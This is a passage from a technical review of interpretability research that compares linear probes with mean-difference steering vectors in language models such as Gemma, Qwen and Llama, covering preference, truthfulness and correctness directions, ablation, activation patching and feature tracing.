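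Matching the texts also changed the truthfulness result on Gemma. The direction at τ now had 130% of the mean difference's effect, mostly because that effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 once the prompt no longer included an instruction to answer carefully. The best steering directions were still further along the path, between 3τ and 10τ.

The direction that changes behaviour most also depends on the method of steering. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment by rotating activations towards each direction without changing their length. In the four cases where rotation could produce the same side effect, the best directions lay between 3τ and 32τ, still beyond the best predictors but further from the mean difference than before. For the intermediate directions, the gate used in this rotation often opened wider on the test prompts than on neutral text, which gave those directions an advantage.

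The difference in steering between the mean difference and the best predictor is smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked the models factual questions and built directions for this concept by comparing questions for which none of six answers was correct with questions for which at least one was. Steering with the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often when they would otherwise have given an uncertain wrong answer, by 44 percentage points on Llama, 30 on Qwen and 18 on Gemma. The probe chosen for prediction produced increases of 32, 28 and 18 points, so it changed behaviour about as much as the mean difference on Qwen and Gemma. Its λ was between 3τ and 32τ, which made it closer to the mean difference than most of the truthfulness probes were.

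Researchers also use different methods to transfer probes and steering vectors between models. A steering vector shifts activations, so they transfer it with a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. A probe computes a score from an activation, so they transfer it with the transpose of a linear map from the second model's activations to the first's. With the appropriate map for each, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC has a ceiling of 1, which makes losses look smaller. On a scale without that ceiling, the probe kept the larger share in nine of the 12.

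### When neither direction corrects the model

Steering with the mean difference instead of a probe's weights does not guarantee control. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's mistakes on medical exam questions. The model answered each training question ten times, and Liu sorted its mistakes into factual errors, broken reasoning and "overthinking", meaning long wrong answers to questions that the model got right at least 60% of the time.

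In Liu's experiments, probe weights and mean-difference vectors pointed in different directions but sorted the three kinds of mistake almost equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show which vector to steer with. Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, including probe weights, mean differences, combinations of several directions and steering at several layers, and none reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions.

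Steering changed 38–56% of answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but the changes did more harm than good or roughly cancelled out. Steering along the component shared by all three kinds of mistake lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. In a check of the software, steering towards refusal increased refusals from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, so the code could change behaviour in the intended direction, though only modestly.

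Liu suggests that steering failed because the directions for mistakes overlap with ones the model needs for reasoning. A simpler reason may be that the signal was weak. One probe distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6% accuracy, but always choosing the more common class would have given 66.7%. However, steering also failed with a better probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the activations may allow some correction that no fixed vector can make.

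Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, added a third kind of vector to the comparison. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic game where a player combines six numbers to reach a target. From 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. It can undo an unhelpful move and try another. The game gives exact labels for whether the target is still reachable at each step and whether the final answer is correct.

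The researchers built one kind of vector from probe weights and another from mean differences. For the third kind, they froze the model and searched for the vector that most increased the probability of a correct final answer when added to the model's activations. This optimisation should avoid the problem of noise-cancelling weights, because it selects a vector by its effect on the output.

By the end of the model's working, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but none of the three steering methods consistently improved the answers. In tests that steered attention heads on 256 problems, the best mean-difference result was five answers corrected and four spoiled. Direct optimisation corrected five and spoiled three, and probe weights applied to all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more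 answers, mostly for the worse.

These counts are too small to rule out a gain of a percentage point or two, and the model is tiny. Even so, the failure of direct optimisation suggests that the choice between weights and mean differences was not the main obstacle. Correctness may be a poor target for a fixed vector because each problem requires a different change to correct the answer, whereas making a review more positive can involve much the same change each time.

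### What this means for preference probes

Gilg and colleagues chose the penalty for the preference vector by how well the probe predicted utilities. If Sadeghi and Becker's results extend to preferences, a direction closer to the covariance end would steer better than the one this criterion selects.

A rough calculation supports the concern. The best penalty on Gemma gives a λ of about 1.2. If the coordinates were standardised, as in the project's earlier write-up, their average variance was 1, so λ was close to τ. Sadeghi and Becker's probes predicted best when λ was near τ, but their truthfulness directions usually steered much less there than the mean difference did. The comparison is inexact because Sadeghi and Becker did not standardise their coordinates and used two-valued labels and smaller models.

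Steering with the preference vector changes Gemma's choices, but it is unclear whether another vector from the same data would work better. Qwen's probe predicts better than Gemma's, yet steering with it had no comparable effect. One possible reason is that the Qwen probe's weights rely more on coordinates that cancel noise. A vector based on the covariance between Qwen's activations and its utilities would test this without any new choices or utilities.

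The covariance vector also has a weakness, because it includes every feature that correlates with preference. In the earlier example of a topic feature that correlates with valuation at 0.8 but does not affect choices, the covariance vector is (1, 0.8). It lies 39 degrees from the valuation feature, and a unit step along it moves the valuation by only 0.78. A probe with almost no penalty points along the valuation feature, so it steers choices better. Which end of the path is better therefore depends on whether the other coordinates mainly share noise with the valuation or mainly vary with it across the task pool. Truthfulness and sentiment seem closer to the first case, but the second may matter more for Gemma's preferences because topic predicts them so well.

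Researchers could compare the preference vector with the covariance vector and several ridge directions between them, setting the steering strengths so that each affects unrelated text equally. Raising the ridge penalty α might reduce accuracy very little, since Gemma's validation correlation hardly changed over a wide range of α. Repeating the comparison on tasks where topic and utility are less correlated would show whether any gain in steering came from changing the topic instead of the preference.

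Activation patterns could also help compare personas. The seven persona probes on Gemma had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, but weights vary more between training sets than patterns do. If the patterns agreed much better than the weights do, the personas would be more alike than their weights suggest. Some agreement would be uninformative, because patterns emphasise the directions in which activations vary most, and those may be similar for every persona whatever it prefers. A fair baseline would be the cosine between patterns computed after shuffling each persona's utilities among the tasks.

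## Does the model use the direction when it chooses?

A direction can be sufficient to change a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Steering tests for sufficiency by pushing the model's activations along the direction, and ablation tests for necessity by removing the direction and checking whether the behaviour changes.

In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's direction is enough to shift a model's preference between word orders. They studied phrases such as "men and women", which speakers usually put in one order, and fitted probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly large collections of text favour that order. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the probabilities the model gave to the two orders. The direction can therefore affect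 the model's choice, but the model might normally choose an order without using it.

Gilg and colleagues ran both tests on the preference vector. They also copied activations from one prompt into another to find where the model stores its choice.

### Steering the two tasks in opposite directions

In the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks in one prompt. They added the preference vector to the activation at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other. They expressed the steering strength as a percentage of the average activation norm at the steered layer, and they presented every pair of tasks in both orders.

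At layer 23 and a strength of 6%, Gemma picked the task that steering pushed up in about 99% of the replies where it made a choice. With the signs reversed, it picked that task about 1% of the time. The two figures are one result, because reversing the signs just swaps which task is pushed up and which is pushed down. By the same symmetry, the rate without steering is 50%.

Even so, the effect is about as large as it could be. Many of the 150 test pairs contained one harmful and one harmless task. Gemma normally has a strong preference in such pairs, but steering controlled those choices about as well as the others. Steering with a random direction of the same length did not move choices towards the steered task.

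Some of the choices behind the test depended partly on the test data. The researchers picked layer 23 using a set of 50 pairs, but two of those pairs were also among the 150 test pairs, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They also chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, partly because replies became less coherent at greater strengths. These choices could exaggerate an effect of a few percentage points, but they could not produce one this large.

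Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of that effect came from pushing a task down. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase. The results for the evil persona fit this explanation. That persona dislikes harmless tasks, and pushing one up raised the chance of that task being chosen to above 70%.

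The vector also worked on all six prompted personas when the researchers steered both tasks. The difference between pushing a task up and pushing it down ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points. Steering with the vector also affects how readily Gemma refuses requests.

The effect of steering depends strongly on the layer. The researchers repeated the experiment at 20 layers, each time using a probe trained at the layer they steered. Steering worked well from layer 17 to layer 26 and had almost no effect above layer 35. Probes predict utilities best at around layer 32, which is outside the range where steering worked well.

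A push of 6% may also move the activations outside their normal range. In 5,376 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1.4% of the activation's length. If the same is true of the preference vector, the push is more than four times the size of the usual component, and Gemma may be responding to values that ordinary prompts never produce. Comparing the push with the natural difference between tasks that Gemma likes and dislikes would settle this.

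### Why an earlier attempt had less effect

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports much weaker steering on the same model. It also added the vector to one task and subtracted it from the other, but several details differed.

| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 | 23 |
| Tasks used to train the probe | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Token used to train the probe | Token that opens the assistant's turn | End-of-turn token |
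| Test pairs | 300 on which Gemma was undecided | 150 with a balance of harmful and harmless tasks |
| Strength | 3% | 6% |
| Result | Shift of about 17 percentage points | Between 1% and 99% |

The layer is the most likely cause, because layer 31 is outside the range where steering later worked. Steering strength may also have contributed, although the earlier effect peaked at 3% and replies lost coherence beyond 5%.

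The choice of pairs is a less obvious explanation. Pairs on which a model is undecided should be easier to shift, so the earlier experiment should have had the larger effect. However, the author judged indecision by pooling results from both task orders. Some "undecided" pairs were therefore pairs where Gemma always picked the task in the same position, and these could be hard to shift. Steering at both layers on the same pairs and at the same strength would show how much the layer contributed.

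### The weak result on Qwen

Gilg and colleagues tried the same steering on Qwen-3.5-122B, using ten pairs of tasks and six layers. They measured the swing, which is the chance of picking a task when steering pushes it up minus the chance when steering pushes it down. The largest swing on Qwen was 0.06, at layer 38, against 0.94 on Gemma. Yet the Qwen probe at that layer predicted utilities better than the Gemma probe at layer 23, with a correlation of 0.946 compared with 0.874.

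Ten pairs are enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested, but too few to distinguish 0.06 from zero. The swing at layer 12 was −0.05, which gives some idea of the noise. At layer 38, the researchers raised the strength from 10% to 200% of the activation's length, and the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 with no steady trend.

The Qwen pilot did not test the range of depths where steering worked on Gemma. On Gemma, steering works between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network and has almost no effect beyond 56%. The six Qwen layers lie at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, and the test of stronger steering used the layer at 79%. If Qwen evaluates tasks at a similar relative depth to Gemma, the pilot would have missed it, so the obvious next test would be to steer at layers 13 to 20.

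Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer. They cite work by Mohsen Fayyaz and others that steered similar models by controlling this routing. Another possible cause is that they steered with the probe's weights instead of the covariance vector. The pilot cannot show which explanation is right, and they draw no firm conclusion from it.

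### Removing the direction

To test whether the preference vector is necessary for Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues removed the activation's component along it at every token, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose again. They compared the most common choice over three runs with the most common choice without the removal. As a control, they did the same with five random directions.

Removing the preference vector left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction left it unchanged in only 75–96%. Gemma can evidently choose between tasks without the preference vector.

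Agreement between most common choices is a coarse measure, because the most common choice would usually stay the same even if the chance of picking a task fell from 95% to 80%. Measuring probabilities on pairs where Gemma is undecided would reveal smaller effects. But the measure did detect the effect of removing random directions, so its coarseness can't explain why removing the preference vector had less effect.

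Gilg and colleagues favour the explanation that many directions contribute to the choice, so removing any one of them has little effect on Gemma's choices. Suppose ten coordinates each carry the same valuation of a task, and the model adds them up. If the total puts task A ahead of task B by 1 on the utility scale, the model picks A 84% of the time. Removing one coordinate reduces the gap to 0.9 and the chance to 82%. A large enough push on that same coordinate would still reverse the choice. This matches the results on Gemma, where steering had a strong effect and removal had almost none.

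The ten coordinates could still work through one underlying direction, their sum, which has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them. The preference vector might be related in the same way to a direction that Gemma uses. After iterated projection removed the preference vector, a new probe could still predict utilities on familiar topics, which makes some version of this explanation plausible. The ablation therefore left much of the information in place.

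The researchers also consider a weaker explanation, that removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. Their controls count against this, because each removed only one direction and still changed 4–25% of Gemma's choices.

A third possibility is that activations have a smaller component along the preference vector than along a random direction. Removing a direction subtracts only that component, so it changes very little if the component is small. A random direction gives some weight to every coordinate, including any with very large values. If the researchers standardised the coordinates before fitting, as in the project's earlier work, the preference vector would tend to give those coordinates little weight. Measuring how much of the activation each removal subtracted would test this explanation.

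Removing random directions lowered agreement, although steering with a random direction had no measured effect. Both results can hold because agreement falls whenever a choice changes, while the steering measure rises only if choices move towards the steered task. Changes towards and away from that task cancel out in the steering measure, but they all lower agreement.

Removing several directions at once would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could remove the first few directions found by iterated projection, then progressively more, and compare the results with those from removing random sets of directions that take away the same amount of activation. If Gemma's valuation is spread over the probe directions, agreement should fall faster than with the random sets. A similar fall in both cases would suggest general damage. If agreement stayed high even when no linear probe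 could predict the utilities, Gemma would have to be using nonlinear information or information from another layer. They would need to repeat the removal at later layers, which might otherwise rebuild the signal.

Developers might want to suppress a behaviour such as sycophancy by removing a safety probe's direction while the model runs. Successful steering with that direction would not show that removing it works, so they have to measure how often the behaviour occurs afterwards.

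### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

Removing a probe's direction had a much larger effect in Tiwari and colleagues' study, changing about 18% of true-or-false answers. Part of the difference may come from how they built the probe. They predicted the activations from the truth labels, rather than the labels from the activations, which gives a direction closer to an activation pattern than to ridge weights. Their test also differed, because they told the model to answer deceptively and counted every change in which of the two answers was more likely.

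Tiwari and colleagues then examined which parts of the direction were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, which is far more than chance would give but still a small minority.

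They next removed sets of 16 features and measured the effect on both the model's answers and the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
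| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much activation, so the amount removed does not explain why fewer answers changed.

The procedure that selected the set in the first row considered both how active each feature was and how closely it aligned with the probe. This set shared only three features with the most aligned set and changed almost three times as many answers. A feature can align closely with a probe but rarely be active, so the model can hardly depend on it. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features matter, though the probe is still useful when combined with activation data.

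In a run with 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the model more honest. The features seem to make the model more likely to answer "True", and removing them makes it more likely to answer "False", whatever the facts. The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

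A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions about cause and effect, some with premises that contradict common sense, such as smoking preventing lung cancer. They derived a direction by comparing each commonsense question with a version that reversed cause and effect. Qwen2.5-7B normally gives different next-token probabilities for the two versions. On 30 pairs, removing the direction reduced this difference by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

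Pushing activations along the same direction changed the model's accuracy on the questions that contradict common sense by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, so the activation at that point can change the answer, but pushing along this one direction is not enough. The samples are small, and the removal and the push were measured with different outcomes. Even so, the result is the reverse of Gemma's, where a push controls the choice and removal hardly affects it.

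### Copying the end-of-turn activation

Patching can show where a model holds its choice. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a pair of tasks and recorded the activation at the end-of-turn token. They then gave it the pair in the opposite order and replaced that token's activation with the recorded one. They also replaced the activation at the following newline, though replacing that activation alone had no effect.

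Suppose Gemma prefers a poem to a proof, whichever is listed first. The poem comes second in the recorded prompt and first in the new one. If the recorded activation indicates "the second task", copying it into the new prompt should make Gemma pick the proof, which is second there.

The experiment used 100 tasks, which make 4,950 pairs. Copying the activation at every layer reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 prompts. When the researchers copied it at only one layer, reversals were rare up to layer 24, increased over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to 34, and almost disappeared at layer 35.

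An early copy probably fails because later layers overwrite it with new information from the tasks. A copy at layer 35 comes too late, because the information has already reached the tokens that produce the answer. Probes still read preferences accurately at the end-of-turn token in these late layers, so the information remains there after the model has stopped using it.

In a follow-up, the researchers used 200 prompts for which the original method reversed about 84% of choices. Replacing both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones reduced the reversal rate to 31%. Keeping the tasks but relabelling them from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced it only to 75%, so the activation doesn't simply store the letter Gemma is about to write.

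Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31% to a positional signal, which favours the first or second task regardless of what that task is. They attribute the other 53 percentage points of the effect to a task-identity signal, which favours a particular task and has an effect only when that task is present.

The evidence for a positional signal is fairly good, because when the two tasks are unrelated, there is no preferred task for the signal to identify. Some of the 31% could still come from general disruption. Copying an activation from a prompt in which Gemma had picked the same position would show how much.

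The task-identity signal is harder to reconcile with the design. In the example, a signal for the poem would favour the poem, which Gemma was already going to pick, so it would make a reversal less likely. More generally, reversing the order moves the task that Gemma picked in the recorded prompt to the other position. The task and position signals must then favour different answers, so they can't both raise the rate of reversals on the same pair.

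Another explanation for the fall from 84% to 31% may be that Gemma's preferences between the new tasks affect the answer through tokens that the researchers did not change, or that the form of the positional signal depends on the original tasks. Researchers could isolate the effect of task identity by pairing the preferred task with a new alternative, sometimes keeping the preferred task in its original position and sometimes moving it to the other.

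### Where the choice forms

The steering and patching results suggest that Gemma evaluates each task at that task's own tokens in layers 17 to 26, where steering changes the evaluation. From about layer 25, attention blocks appear to carry the result to the end-of-turn token. The tokens that begin the reply then appear to read it there, finishing by layer 35. Gilg and colleagues say they have tentative evidence that the end-of-turn token stores the choice.

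In an experiment in the earlier write-up, the author had Gemma rate single tasks while he steered at layer 31. Steering the task's tokens had no noticeable effect on the ratings, but steering at the token that opens the assistant's turn had a clear effect in two of the three response formats. These results fit the proposed sequence, in which the evaluation would already have left the task's tokens by layer 31.

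The account is less informative about the preference vector itself. Patching copies all 5,376 coordinates of the activation, so it shows that the choice passes through the end-of-turn token but not which direction carries it. In a prompt with two tasks, the end-of-turn activation has to indicate which one to pick, and a probe trained on single tasks does not measure that. Copying only the component along the preference vector would show whether the vector has any role at this stage.

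### Tracing a probe's score back to its causes

If a model uses the information a probe detects, the features behind the probe's score should overlap with those behind the model's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the two sets of features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which reproduce each block's output from a small number of active features. This let them trace which features contributed most to a mean-difference probe's score and which contributed most to the model's most likely next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two sets.

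For toxicity on Gemma, removing the features specific to the probe cut the probe's average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features specific to the token changed the token every time and left the score at 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-specific features lowered the score from 42 to 30 and changed 25% of tokens. Removing the shared features lowered it to 3 and changed 67%.

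Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and produce output through largely separate computations. Their procedure accounts for part of this result, because they select the probe's own features from those that contribute little to the next token and then find that removing them rarely changes it. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. Whether a quoted insult is toxic might make no difference to the next word but still affect what the model writes a sentence later.

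The shared features are more informative. Removing them in the toxicity experiment lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed 38% of tokens, so even there the features behind the score overlapped with those behind the output. For preferences, researchers could trace which features contribute to the probe's score for each task and which contribute to Gemma's decision to begin its reply with "Task A" or "Task B". If the same features contributed heavily to both, and removing them changed the choice, that would be better evidence than steering that the model ordinarily uses the direction when it chooses.

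### How much of the claim holds?

There is strong evidence that Gemma's later layers respond to movement along the preference vector at the task tokens, and that this response can override almost any preference between two tasks. Gemma probably does not need the vector, at least for choices it makes reliably, but it may still ordinarily use the vector as one of several sources. For Qwen, there is not yet good evidence even that a push along the vector changes the choice.

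Using only values that occur naturally, researchers could swap the average components of two tasks in a prompt along the preference vector and leave everything else unchanged. If Gemma's preference depended entirely on that component, its choice probabilities would reverse. If only a tenth of a utility gap of 1 depended on it, the gap would shrink to 0.8, and the chance of picking the preferred task would fall from 84% to 79%. The size of the change would measure how much the vector contributes when Gemma chooses normally.
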